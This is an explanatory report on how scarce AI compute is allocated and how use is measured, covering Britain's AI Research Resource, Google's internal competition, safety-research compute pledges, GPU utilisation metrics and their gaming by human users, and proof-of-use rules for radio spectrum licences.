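The argument for ranking users by purpose starts with who benefits. A company that finishes a product sooner collects the revenue, so it can bid for chips up to roughly what the product will earn. If a test shows that a model could help someone build a weapon, most of the people it protects will never hear of it, and none of them will pay for it, so the tester's bid is a poor measure of the test's value. Bids are similarly poor measures for public science, whose results anyone can use, and for emergencies, when the person who needs the machine may have had no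 reason to budget for it.

Reservations and use-it-or-lose-it rules do little to direct scarce compute to the most important work. A reservation protects whoever booked early, and a use-it-or-lose-it rule protects whoever keeps the chips busy, whether or not their work is important. So someone has to compare the uses directly, and that person may not understand the work or may have a stake in the decision.

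### Britain's national machines

Britain ranks users of its AI Research Resource (AIRR), two public supercomputers called Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge, according to the UK government's *AI Research Resource*. The priorities come from its *UK Compute Roadmap* of July 2025, whose principles include "Big bets over small wins" and "Inclusivity, but not equality". Any kind of British organisation can apply, but the largest awards go to fields the government has chosen, such as fusion energy, medical research and quantum technology.

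Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three routes:

| Route | Meant for | GPU-hours per project | Time to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in any British organisation | Up to 10,000 | Up to 3 months |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 | Up to 3 months |
| AI Open Access | Projects in the priority fields | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months |

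A Gateway project could run about five GPUs continuously for its three months, and the largest Open Access project could run 160 for a year. Staff assess applications to the two small routes as they arrive, while Open Access applicants compete in rounds with fixed deadlines. For one earlier round of larger awards, UKRI, the public body that funds British research, expected applicants to have already used a small award to show that their plans were feasible.

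The 2026 Open Access round had up to 8 million GPU-hours, enough for only five projects of the maximum size or 160 of the minimum, according to the UK government's *AI open access call*. Under its *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, each applicant in the round reviews up to five other proposals within three or four weeks, and anyone who misses the deadline has their own proposal rejected.

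Applicants who review each other's proposals have a reason to mark their rivals down. To prevent this, UKRI assigns reviewers to different pools from the applicants they review (UKRI, *AIRR access*, 2025). Each pool has its own budget of GPU-hours, so a harsh mark doesn't free any hours for the reviewer's own project. UKRI then sorts proposals into three tiers. It gives hours to the top tier first, then to the middle tier until they run out, with a partial lottery where there aren't enough for everyone. A lottery is a sensible way to settle close cases because reviewers can usually tell strong proposals from weak ones but not the fortieth best from the forty-first.

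The roadmap guarantees dedicated compute to AISI and to Sovereign AI, a government unit that backs British AI companies, so neither has to compete for it. Each decides how to use its capacity. The guarantee doesn't specify a percentage, so outsiders can't tell from it how much either gives up or gains when the machines are busy. AISI uses Isambard-AI for work ranging from everyday coding to training large models, according to the University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants* (2026).

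Sovereign AI offers each start-up up to 1 million GPU-hours. It ranks applicants by strategic relevance to Britain, growth plans, technical quality and need for compute. In three months it received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours, according to TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece*, an opinion piece by an employee of a company that sells compute. Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 GPUs, would take about 17 months to supply that many hours, even with every GPU running nonstop.

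Under the terms of the Open Access call, the government can also pause a project to make room for high-priority projects or urgent national needs. It promises to give as much notice as possible and to help with rescheduling. Pre-empting whole projects in this way lets the government respond to a crisis without keeping a block of chips idle all year.

The ranking has barely been tested under scarcity. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, summarises an evaluation of AIRR's early operation by the consultancy London Economics, which the government published in November 2026. Capacity was sufficient to meet demand in the period studied, when 43 universities ran 414 projects. About two-fifths of users credited AIRR with new innovations, products or services. These results suggest that the machines are useful, but they can't show whether officials would choose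 well among good projects, because there was room for nearly everyone. London Economics also warned that capacity was starting to look tight as Sovereign AI's awards took effect.

The United States has a similar programme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation launched a pilot in January 2024, with safe and trustworthy AI among its first themes. In *The NAIRR Pilot*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted about 3.3 million GPU-hours or node-hours in the pilot. It estimated that the total was probably enough to train a model like GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4. By that estimate, even safety researchers ranked first could not have trained a model of GPT-4's size with the pilot's compute.

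### Research against paying customers at Google

Companies rank users less openly and give more weight to revenue. In May 2026 the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* described how Google's researchers compete for chips with its search business and cloud customers. Google says it has a rigorous process for balancing customers' needs with long-term research. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that leaders make sure Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, has what it needs to build the most advanced models.

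Researchers whose work doesn't feed into Gemini, Google's main model, have a harder time getting compute. Andrew Dai, then at Google, found that Gemini couldn't tell from photographs who was winning a board game. He wanted to work on this kind of visual reasoning, concluded that Google wouldn't provide enough compute, and left to start a company. Google still has a pool of compute for individual researchers, but it shrinks while the company trains a large model. Dai says that one such training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and that some people abandoned their work.

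Researchers have adapted to the ranking by changing what they study to fit what leaders reward. Dai says that those who want more compute often choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini. This is subtler than exaggeration because the claims on their applications can be true, while projects that would have ranked low may never be proposed.

Google Brain, which Google merged with DeepMind in 2023, once gave each researcher credits to buy chips at a price that moved with demand. Colleagues pooled their credits and used one another's during holidays or at night. Small, odd projects could survive without a manager's approval. But credits would have made it harder to concentrate chips on one very large model when Google was trying to catch up with ChatGPT.

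Most of these accounts come from people who left Google to found or join start-ups, so they may overstate how bad things were. But their complaints fit what Google says about its priorities. If a company ranks users by purpose and its main purpose is to build the best model, exploratory research will rank low, and so might safety research that doesn't help the next release.

### Compute promised to safety research

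One remedy is to set aside a share of compute before ranking users. OpenAI tried this in July 2023, when it created its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over the next four years.

Less than a year later, in May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, even though it never came close to using 20%.

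OpenAI also promised a fixed amount, twenty per cent of the compute it had secured by July 2023. Suppose it had 100 units then and 1,000 units three years later. The promised 20 units would by then have been only 2% of the total, and spread over four years they would have come to 5 units a year. OpenAI hadn't promised a share of its current compute, which would have grown with the company.

In August 2024 Sam Altman restated the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company, which covers far more than one team's research. If it includes the filters that block misuse of OpenAI's products, those could take up much of the 20% as the number of users grows, and researchers studying how to control future models might get no more than before. To check such a promise, an outsider would need to know the company's total compute, how much of it goes to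 safety and what the company counts as safety.

More recent promises are about people. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, in addition to the dozens it had already moved, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Moving senior engineers is expensive, so it is a fairly credible sign of the company's priorities. But the announcement did not include a share of compute, and Dai's experience at Google suggests that a researcher without chips may not get far.

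### Two weeks in which safety work goes first

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced another way to favour safety research. For 14 days after it trains a new frontier model, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work is exempt. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Dario Amodei wants to stop a new model from starting immediately on its successor. He said the wait may grow longer and proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days.

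This ranks the uses of a model, whereas OpenAI's promise was about chips. Safety researchers can use the new model for two weeks without competition from capabilities researchers. They don't necessarily get more GPUs, though, because capabilities teams can keep using their chips for work with the previous model.

How much a wait matters depends on how often new models arrive. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and its next models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 48 days later on 9 November. If frontier models kept appearing at that interval, capabilities researchers would have the newest one about 70% of the time under a 14-day rule. Under a 60-day rule they would never have it, because a successor would arrive before the wait ended. Release dates are only a rough guide to when training ends, but the difference between Anthropic's own rule and the one Amodei wants in law is clearly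 large.

The blog Tech Trenches, whose author works with AI coding agents, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company follows the rule. Anthropic decides what counts as capabilities work, and it has not promised to publish a log of which jobs used the new model. The blog also points out that Amodei's essay announcing the rule says nobody should rely on large technology companies' self-regulation as a complete solution.

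Amodei partly answers this objection in his essay, where he says an evaluator could judge where capabilities work ends and safety work begins. He also notes that Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators. If Anthropic recorded every job that used a new model in its first 14 days, with a stated purpose, evaluators could inspect a sample and publish how many they disagreed with. Anthropic doesn't commit to this in the announcement, so the objection is right about the rule as it stands, though the log would be easy to add.

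A log wouldn't settle the harder cases, where the same work may serve both safety and capabilities. For example, Anthropic is improving its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks it trains models on, to make its models better aligned. This may well make the next model more capable too. An engineer could label this safety work in good faith, even though a sceptical evaluator would have equally good reason to call it capabilities work.

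### What ranking costs

British operators told Zachariadis and colleagues that careful ranking takes 60 to 100 person-hours per review and months of waiting. Early-career researchers and people in fields new to large machines, such as biology and the social sciences, have the most trouble with such processes because they often lack a colleague who knows how to write the application. Ranking may therefore miss some of the most important work it is meant to find.

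Peer review by applicants is faster. In the 2026 Open Access round, applications closed on 17 July and the first projects could start on 24 August, a little over five weeks later. But applicants now do much of the work. If 100 applicants each do five reviews and spend two hours on each, the total is 1,000 hours, including the time of applicants who win nothing.

Officials can decide faster still if they accept a rougher judgement. In summer 2025 the UK government gave researchers one week to answer 17 questions, and an independent panel then quickly judged the proposals against four priority areas (*Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity*, 2025). For small requests, Zachariadis and colleagues recommend a light review, then monitoring how people use the hours. They estimate that a national rapid route would need about a third of one person's time and £30,000 a year. That seems good value, since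 a bad award of 10,000 GPU-hours wastes about two hours of Isambard-AI's full capacity.

People also disagree about what the ranking should reward. The ten respondents to the same study's survey did not share a definition of fairness. Some favoured scientific merit, some favoured equal access, and others wanted time allocated by funding contributions or national priorities. A committee can give each criterion a weight, but people will then disagree about the weights.

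Applicants will exaggerate if it helps them. Ai2's researchers ended up marking every job HIGH, and Zachariadis and colleagues warn that schedulers which rely on users to declare their own urgency invite the same exaggeration. New information about some jobs can also change the waits of users who reported nothing new, and a false claim of urgency could presumably do the same. In one simulation, Zachariadis and colleagues shortened the running times of a fifth of the jobs in a crowded queue, which cut the average wait from 222 to 195 minutes. Many of the other jobs also moved, because the scheduler reordered the queue. When it kept the original order, the average fell further, to 173 minutes.

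### A simulated test of deadlines and value

Zachariadis and colleagues also tested how much useful work a scheduler loses if it runs jobs in the wrong order. They simulated 500 jobs, each with a deadline and a scientific value, worth 2,388 units in total. They compared three ordinary rules, which scheduled jobs as they arrived, with an optimiser that planned the whole schedule from a full list of jobs given in advance.

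| Rule | Jobs finished on time | Average wait, minutes | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser with full information | 500 | 1,055 | 61% |
| First come, first served | 341 | 557 | 82% |
| The same, with priority for deadlines | 340 | 563 | 82% |
| The same, with priority for value | 339 | 562 | 82% |

The optimiser preserved all 2,388 units, while the ordinary rules preserved between 1,552 and 1,612, or about two-thirds. Yet the ordinary rules produced shorter waits and kept machines busier, so an operator who looked only at those two measures would have preferred them. This is a good reason not to treat utilisation as the goal.

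The last rule in the table took value into account but did no better than first come, first served. Unlike the other rules, the optimiser had information about the future. The result is therefore weaker support for ranking by value than it is often taken to be. Zachariadis and colleagues present it as such support, blaming the loss on schedulers that ignore value.

Suppose a machine is free at ten in the morning, and the scheduler starts the only job waiting, which is worth 1 unit and takes twelve hours. At eleven a job worth 10 units arrives, which takes six hours and must finish by six in the evening. Even if the scheduler knows both values, it can't finish the second job on time without interrupting the first, which the study's model doesn't allow. The optimiser would have left the machine idle for an hour. If real clusters behave like this, letting schedulers interrupt jobs or keeping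 some capacity spare may help urgent work more than ranking the queue better.

The experiment is only a rough guide to real clusters. The jobs were artificial, and the researchers assigned their values. They used 500 jobs to keep the optimiser's task manageable, and they ran one sample instead of averaging over many. Nobody in the simulation exaggerated the value of their jobs, although the researchers expect real users to do so. Zachariadis and colleagues recommend an 18-month pilot to test value-based priority with both honest and strategic users before any centre adopts it. They estimate that the pilot would cost about £230,000.

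### Whether a worthy set-aside should lapse

AIRR already limits how long ordinary projects can keep unused hours. Gateway users have three months to use theirs, and officials refuse requests to significantly delay the start of an Open Access award. It is less clear what should happen when AISI, or a safety team inside a company, leaves its guaranteed share idle.

The argument for letting an unused set-aside lapse is that idle chips don't make anyone safer. The set-aside exists to support safety work, so if there is none this month, a cancer researcher in the queue has a better claim to the chips. An unused set-aside also gives its opponents an easy reason to abolish it. And if the safety team faces no consequences for requesting too much compute, it will probably do so, as other teams do.

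The argument against use-it-or-lose-it rules is that safety work comes in bursts. Suppose a company with 10,000 GPUs sets aside 2,000 for safety research. For ten weeks the safety team prepares its tests and uses 500. Then, in the two weeks before a release, it needs 3,000. Even if it gets all 3,000, its use over the twelve weeks equals only 46% of the GPU-hours set aside. If an administrator had cut the set-aside to match use after ten weeks, the team would have had 500 GPUs for tests that needed 3,000. It could have protected its set-aside by running pointless jobs during the quiet weeks.

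Both sides can get most of what they want if the team's budget is in GPU-hours over several months and other people can borrow its chips until it needs them. The team would then have plenty of hours left for the 3,000 GPUs, provided it could recall the chips it had lent and pre-empt jobs on some others. AISI may find lending harder because the roadmap says its work needs compute in trusted environments, which outside users might not be allowed to use.

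OpenAI's experience is a reason for more caution about use-it-or-lose-it rules inside companies. According to Fortune's sources, the Superalignment team fell far short of 20% while the company's leaders were refusing its requests. Under a plain use-it-or-lose-it rule, those leaders could have refused the requests and then cited the low use to cancel the set-aside. A fair rule would have to count hours the team requested but didn't get as used, and someone other than the company's leaders would have to keep the count.

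## Can use be measured on a computing cluster?

Measuring use requires deciding what counts as use, and common measures can give very different results for the same chip. If a use-it-or-lose-it rule relies on a poor measure, honest users may lose GPUs they need while others keep theirs by making them appear busy.

### From assigned chips to arithmetic

The crudest measure is occupancy, the share of available GPU-hours that the scheduler assigns to jobs. Schedulers already record this, so collecting it takes little effort, but it doesn't show how much the GPUs are used. Slurm, for example, records which job holds a GPU but not whether the GPU is busy. Some centres publish occupancy under a more flattering name. The University of Chicago's *Utilization* page reports 77.7% for its cluster, which is occupancy by the page's own definition.

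The commonly quoted percentage for GPU use comes from nvidia-smi, a standard monitoring tool. It is the share of time in which the chip is running any program or copying data. A GPU contains many processing units that can work in parallel, and this percentage doesn't measure how many are busy. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) tested it with an endless loop on Nvidia's A100, which has 108 such units. A loop that occupies one unit can show up as 100% use while the other 107 are idle.

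A finer measure is the average share of processing units that have work, which Nvidia's data-centre software reports as "SM activity". The one-unit loop scores 0.9% on this measure. But a unit counts as active even while it waits for data from memory, and a loop that ran on all 108 units would score about 100%.

The finest common measure compares the arithmetic a training run needs with the most the chips could do. It is called model FLOP utilisation, or MFU (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers):

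MFU = (tokens per second × operations needed per token) / (number of GPUs × peak operations per second of each)

Suppose a run uses 8 GPUs, each with a peak of 300 trillion operations a second. The model needs 42 billion operations per token, and the run processes 10,000 tokens a second. The run therefore needs 420 trillion operations a second out of a possible 2,400 trillion, so its MFU is 17.5%. The same run could show nearly 100% utilization on nvidia-smi, because each GPU almost always has some program running.

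That run is fairly typical. Nvidia (2026) measured a close substitute for MFU over 54.8 million GPU-hours and found an average of 17.2% for language model training. The best-tuned runs reached 30% to 40%. Much of the shortfall comes from work the formula leaves out. In one study of BERT, an older language model, matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the running time. Even if the multiplication had run at the chip's full speed, the score could not have passed 61%.

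A related measure, hardware FLOP utilisation, counts all the arithmetic the chip performs, including repeated calculations. Training programs often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. If the run above repeated 14 billion operations per token, its hardware FLOP utilisation would be 23.3%, but its MFU would still be 17.5% and it would train no faster. A use condition based on hardware FLOP utilisation would therefore reward people for repeating work.

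MFU is also awkward to collect. The operations per token have to be worked out for every model, and counting operations on the chip slows jobs down. Nvidia instead estimates MFU from how fast the chip is running and how busy its tensor cores (the parts that multiply matrices) are. In its tests, the estimate was on average within one percentage point of the MFU that the training software reported. This works for programs that rely on tensor cores, but a simulation that makes little use of them would score badly even if it were well written. That could matter on the cluster that Sheinberg and colleagues studied, where chemists and chemical engineers reserved 61% of the GPU time.

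A low score is therefore poor evidence that chips are idle. The Information reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had an MFU of about 11% across around 500,000 GPUs, according to a person who saw an internal memo. A researcher at a rival called this appallingly low, but added that most competitors struggled to pass 40%. benchmark.pl's *Sztuczna inteligencja marnuje miliardy. Wąskie gardła hamują rozwój*, a Polish account of the report, inferred that only tens of thousands of xAI's chips were effectively at work. But every chip might have been running a job slowly, with none free for anyone else.

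### Dividing use by occupancy

Zachariadis and colleagues recommend that British centres report utilisation divided by occupancy. In the cluster of 1,000 GPUs described earlier, the team that holds 400 and uses 100 would score 25%. The other users, who hold 600 and use them all, would score 100%, and the whole cluster would score 70%. Reporting this ratio for each team would identify the one that underuses its GPUs, which occupancy alone can't do.

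The result depends on the numerator, for which Zachariadis and colleagues suggest either hours of delivered computing or arithmetic operations. If the 700 working GPUs all ran at an MFU of 17.5%, the cluster would score 70% in hours and about 12% in arithmetic. Hours seem the better choice for a use condition, because the arithmetic measure doesn't distinguish idle chips from slow software. The researchers also want centres to report at least one measure of results alongside the ratio.

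A second recommendation is to compare what each job requested with what it used, and to let an account's record affect its later priority. This would work well enough for GPUs, but penalising every bad estimate of running time would penalise most users. Sheinberg and colleagues found that only about 20% of jobs ran for a time within a factor of two of the request. About a third ran until the scheduler stopped them, some of them on purpose. Penalties for bad time estimates would therefore have to be small or reserved for extreme cases.

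Cost is a weak objection. Zachariadis and colleagues estimate that the ratio would cost about £50,000, the checks on requests £90,000, and the shared data standard that both depend on £140,000. 300 idle B300s would waste that much in under two weeks at Nebius's December spot price.

### How idle the chips are

Published idle rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Sheinberg and colleagues sampled 319 GPUs on a university cluster every tenth of a second over ten days in autumn 2024. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, sampled 756 GPUs on another academic cluster every second from early February to early March 2026, and looked at jobs lasting two hours or more. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, analysed 40 million job records released by the Chinese company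 Alibaba. The table also includes Shi and colleagues' replay of Ant Group's less popular models.

| Study | What counts as idle | Idle share |
|---|---|---|
| Sheinberg and colleagues | Processing units without work, across the cluster | 71% of capacity |
| Sheinberg and colleagues | GPUs held by jobs that never used them | 2.8% of reserved GPU time |
| Lei and colleagues | No program loaded on the GPU | 24% of GPU time in long jobs |
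| Lei and colleagues | Program loaded, but almost no activity for at least 5 seconds | 15% of GPU time in long jobs |
| Shi and colleagues | Time after the first 60 seconds without a request | 48% of GPU time |
| Zhang and Liao | Job never finished starting up | 53% of job records |

The gap between 71% and 2.8%, on the same machines in the same ten days, matters most for use-it-or-lose-it rules. Few jobs left their GPU completely unused, but half of all jobs averaged under 5% activity. Meanwhile, the median wait was nearly two hours for one GPU and two days for several. Ending the jobs that never used their GPU would have freed at most 2.8% of the reserved time. To recover the rest, the centre would have to let jobs share GPUs. This looks feasible because three-quarters of single-GPU jobs never used more than a fifth of the GPU's memory and kept less than a fifth of its units busy.

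A rule like Florida's, which is triggered by an idle hour, could recover more than that because it also covers jobs that use their GPU only some of the time. The 24% that Lei and colleagues found suggests there can be plenty of this idle time. Some of it is legitimate, such as when a job downloads a large model before it starts computing. Many of the shorter pauses came just after data had moved between the GPU and the rest of the machine, so a rule that acted within seconds would mostly penalize jobs for slow connections.

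The Alibaba figure counts attempts to run a job, so an attempt that failed within a minute counts as much as one that held eight GPUs for a day. Zhang and Liao also simulated how a cluster chooses which jobs to admit. In the simulation, jobs that would never start held 44% of the GPUs. That share fell to 27% when the scheduler favoured jobs that past records suggested would start. A cluster can therefore prevent some idle time by choosing which jobs to admit, without measuring anyone's use afterwards.

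### Where the 5% figure comes from

The most widely quoted figure on idle GPUs comes from Cast AI's *kubernetes optimization report* (2026), which put average GPU utilisation at 5%. The company measured utilisation directly, up to April 2026, on Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud clusters that run Kubernetes, a common system for managing programs across many machines.

Cast AI measured organisations before they switched on its cost-cutting software, and companies that look for such software probably waste more than most. The sample also leaves out supercomputers and the clusters that AI companies run in their own data centres. The report uses "GPU utilization" in more than one sense. In an example of several programs sharing chips, the figure rises to between 200% and 300%, which can't be a share of a chip's capacity.

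An average use of 5% could mean that 95 of every 100 GPUs are free, or that all 100 are in use a twentieth of the time, in which case a scheduler couldn't reassign any of them without interrupting someone. TechRadar's *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* adopts the first reading. It is an opinion piece by an employee of io.net, which connects people who have spare GPUs with people who want them. Cast AI itself describes one cluster of 136 H200s that sustained 49%.

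A survey by the technology outlet VentureBeat appears to support the low figure. *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news site 机器之心, reports that 79% of the 385 respondents said their GPUs were idle at least half the time. These answers are impressions, some from consultants answering for clients, and the article points out that some companies may hold GPUs back for peaks in demand. A review cited by Zhang and Liao is a better guide to large, professionally run clusters. It puts typical use at Alibaba, Microsoft and others between 25% and 50%. That range still leaves a lot of capacity unused, but 5% shouldn't be taken as the norm.

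### What people do when someone is measuring

The story of the search company whose users added infinite loops comes from *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011). It is an anecdote about an unnamed company, from before GPUs mattered much, but the same trick works on a GPU. A finer measure of use makes the trick more laborious but doesn't prevent it.

| What runs on the reserved GPU | Chips assigned | nvidia-smi | Processing units active | Share of peak arithmetic |
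|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Endless loop on one unit | 100% | Up to 100% | 0.9% | About 0% |
| Endless loop on every unit | 100% | About 100% | About 100% | About 0% |
| Training on data nobody needs | 100% | About 100% | As in a real run | As in a real run |

The empty jobs that Ai2's researchers placed on GPUs belong in the top row, so even nvidia-smi would have revealed them. No meter can detect the pointless training run in the bottom row. Setting one up takes more effort than writing a loop, but an AI laboratory already has the code.

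People can waste chips this way without cheating. *Sharing research compute*, an unsigned and undated document about practices at Google, describes occasional drives called "utilization code yellow", in which programme managers encouraged people to use more compute so that their groups would fill their quotas. It also describes groups that filled the unused part of their quota with low-value hyperparameter sweeps, which train many versions of a model with slightly different settings. The document has no known author, so it is weak evidence of how often this happened at Google, but one would expect such behaviour wherever next year's quota depends on this year's use.

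According to benchmark.pl, some AI researchers inflate their GPU figures because they are afraid of losing the chips. It doesn't name them or say how many there are, and neither it nor any of the cluster studies above estimates how much measured activity is fake. An operator who adopts a use condition should therefore expect some sham use, but can't tell from these sources whether it will be 1% or 20% of measured activity.

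The Google document suggests rewarding people for staying under their limit, as the company's travel policy did. Employees had a firm cap on the price of a flight, and anyone who spent less earned points towards an upgrade on a later trip. Rewarding unused computing hours this way would give groups a reason to request too many at the start, so a computing centre would still need to limit requests.

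### Useful work that looks idle

A sweep that nobody needs still scores well on every measure in the table, because it is real computation. Ai2 therefore tracks the value of work separately. It ranks its goals as a pyramid, with working hardware at the base, then occupancy, then impact (how often the most valuable jobs get the chips), and utilisation at the top. Impact depends on what the institute's leaders think the research is worth, while software can record the other three.

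Valuable work can also score badly. Zachariadis and colleagues point out that interactive sessions have to stay on to preserve their state, so they tie up machines even while nobody is typing. An evaluator who studies a model's internals is likely to work this way, running a short experiment, reading the output for an hour and then deciding what to try next. Prompting a model also uses little of a chip's arithmetic capacity, because the chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory. If a developer set a minimum MFU for the compute it lends to evaluators, a careful evaluator could fall short while one who ran thousands of routine prompts passed.

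Pressure to look busy can also waste electricity. Lei and colleagues found that one type of GPU drew about 35 watts with no program loaded and 110 watts with a program loaded but inactive. If the team with 300 spare GPUs of that type loaded a program on each to look busy, it would use an extra 540 kilowatt-hours a day and compute nothing. An electricity meter is therefore not a reliable simple test of use, because power draw rises even when the loaded program is inactive.

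Administrators can reliably use measurements to find chips that have run nothing for hours while other people wait, and can then ask why. Measurements are a bad basis for demanding, say, 60% utilisation, because users could easily game that target and honest ones would miss it for reasons beyond their control.

### What monitoring gives away

Collecting the data puts almost no load on the machines. The tool that Sheinberg and colleagues wrote used less than 1% of one processor core on each machine. People are more likely to object to what the data reveals. Privacy was one reason British operators couldn't release their job logs to Zachariadis and colleagues. Mila tells its researchers that it looks only at hardware readings and never at private data or source code. Lei and colleagues let users opt out, which is considerate in a study but would defeat a use condition, because the people with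 idle chips would be the first to opt out.

Sheinberg and colleagues found that jobs on several GPUs exchange data in regular bursts. Someone with a detailed record of hardware readings from an AI company's cluster could probably tell from those alone when it was training a large model and roughly how big the run was. Calculating a true MFU figure requires disclosing even more, because the operations per token depend on the model's design, which Anthropic keeps even from the METR staff working in its offices. An evaluator who uses the developer's machines also has a confidentiality concern, because the developer could see when the tests ran, and perhaps whether the evaluator was only querying the model or retraining it.

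An operator can avoid most of this by collecting less. It needs only a daily count of GPUs that ran nothing, not a reading every second, to notice that a team leaves 300 of its 400 GPUs idle. The machines could produce that count themselves and delete the detailed readings. For a safety team's guaranteed share, an embedded evaluator could receive the count and a list of the requests the company turned down. The count would miss sham use, but a determined user can fool the detailed measures too.

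## Proof of use in radio spectrum, satellite filings and trademarks

Long before GPUs were rented, holders of radio licences, satellite filings and trademarks had to prove that they used them. Some met the requirement with sham use, such as installing equipment only briefly or using a satellite that soon moved elsewhere. Regulators also had to choose whether to accept the holder's own declaration, audit a random sample or wait for a rival to complain.

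### Build-out deadlines for radio licences

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the radio frequencies that American companies use. A licence can keep others off a frequency across a whole region, even if the holder transmits nothing. Most wireless licences therefore have a build-out requirement, under which the holder must build a network or offer service by a deadline or lose the licence.

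*Spectrum Management* (2014), a review by the Government Accountability Office, describes how much these requirements vary. Some mobile-phone licences required service to a third of the area's population within five years and two-thirds within ten. A company's two-way radio system had to be operating within 12 months. Holders of licences in the 39 GHz band had ten years to provide "substantial service", a term the FCC left vague because it couldn't predict what they would build.

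Holders declare online that they have met the requirement. If a holder doesn't, the FCC's software lists the licence for termination 30 days after the deadline and terminates it 30 days later, unless the holder shows that it built in time. Holders of auctioned licences also send maps and other documents for staff to review, but the FCC doesn't send anyone to check that the network exists.

GAO examined 26,217 licences in five services. The remaining licences in each row had mixed outcomes, or ended before the deadline.

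| Service | Licences | Requirement met | Terminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones (broadband PCS) | 3,558 | 88% | 2% |
| Paging and two-way radio at 220 MHz | 963 | 19% | 55% |
| Fixed links at 39 GHz | 1,672 | 50% | 29% |
| Other fixed microwave links | 10,478 | 60% | 21% |
| Business radio | 9,546 | 96% | 3% |
| All five | 26,217 | 75% | 14% |

These figures show that the FCC does take licences away. They are weaker evidence that the other holders were using theirs, because "met" means only that the holder said it had met the requirement and the FCC did not object.

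The FCC also extended deadlines, granting 74% of requests for more time. Every 39 GHz licence in the sample had at least one such request, largely because suitable equipment wasn't available. FCC officials told GAO that licence holders usually check with staff before applying, so they rarely file weak requests. One expert thought the extensions had given the impression that the FCC doesn't necessarily enforce its deadlines.

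### Equipment that didn't stay

The case of Straight Path, which held about 1,000 licences in high-frequency bands, shows that a declaration of use can be weak evidence of actual use. In November 2015 an anonymous report alleged that most of the systems listed in the company's 39 GHz filings had never existed. The report's title included the company's stock ticker, so its author may have hoped to profit from a fall in the share price.

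Straight Path hired a law firm to investigate. According to the FCC's *Consent Decree* of January 2017, the investigators concluded that the company's predecessors had installed equipment at the sites, but probably for only a short time at each. They found no evidence that any of it was still there. Straight Path argued that its filings had satisfied the rule and that the FCC had accepted them. This defence was arguable because "substantial service" had no precise meaning. GAO may well have counted some of these licences as having met the requirement.

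Under the settlement, Straight Path paid $15 million, gave up 196 licences and agreed to sell the rest, with 20% of the proceeds going to the Treasury. Verizon bought them, and the FCC (2018) announced that the Treasury's share was $614.3 million, which implies proceeds of about $3.1 billion. This was the largest civil penalty any company had paid to settle an FCC investigation, but the owners kept about four-fifths of the sale price of licences that had barely been used.

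### EchoStar and the satellite that listened

EchoStar had built a real network, so the dispute over its licences was about how much use was enough. In 2019 DISH, which EchoStar later acquired, promised to build a fourth national mobile network as part of the settlement that let T-Mobile merge with Sprint. It had to offer 5G to 70% of the population by June 2023. That September, the FCC confirmed that DISH had met its deadlines for particular bands, including the population targets, according to Rhodes and McVeigh in *EchoStar Says SpaceX’s 2 GHz FCC Filings Represent ‘Anticompetitive’ Attempts*. EchoStar certified the remaining speed tests in March 2024, after an outside monitor had reviewed them. Later that year the FCC gave EchoStar more time on other licences, on condition that it cover 80% of the population.

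SpaceX wanted EchoStar's frequencies around 2 GHz for a service that connects ordinary phones to satellites. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Reviews EchoStar’s 2 GHz Spectrum Rights* reports that SpaceX asked the FCC on 20 March 2025 to find that EchoStar's satellite rights in the band had expired. On 14 April, SpaceX presented measurements of signal power that one of its Starlink satellites had recorded over Alaska, the Northeast and the West. It said EchoStar was using less than 5% of what one would expect from a real network operator.

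EchoStar called the method "completely nonsensical", because its licences required it to cover people and SpaceX had measured places. It said it reached over 80% of the population from more than 23,000 sites. Payload's *SpaceX’s Spectrum Surveillance Ups Ante in FCC Fight* suggests both could be right if SpaceX measured thinly populated areas. They could also both be right in a city, because an area is covered if a phone could connect there, even if none does. Coverage is therefore closer to occupancy than to utilisation.

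In May the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, wrote to EchoStar that it had repeatedly missed requirements in other bands and could lose licences (Communications Daily's *Carr Opening Investigation Into EchoStars 5G Buildout* (2025)). The FCC also opened a review of who should use the 2 GHz band. In *The Curious Case of Brendan Carr Versus EchoStar*, Spiwak (2025), who heads a policy research centre, objected that Carr's letter offered no meaningful statistics and that EchoStar had relied on terms the FCC's own staff had agreed to. Spiwak also warned that the accusation could be self-fulfilling, because lenders who expect a company to lose its licences will charge it more, and it will then struggle to build its network.

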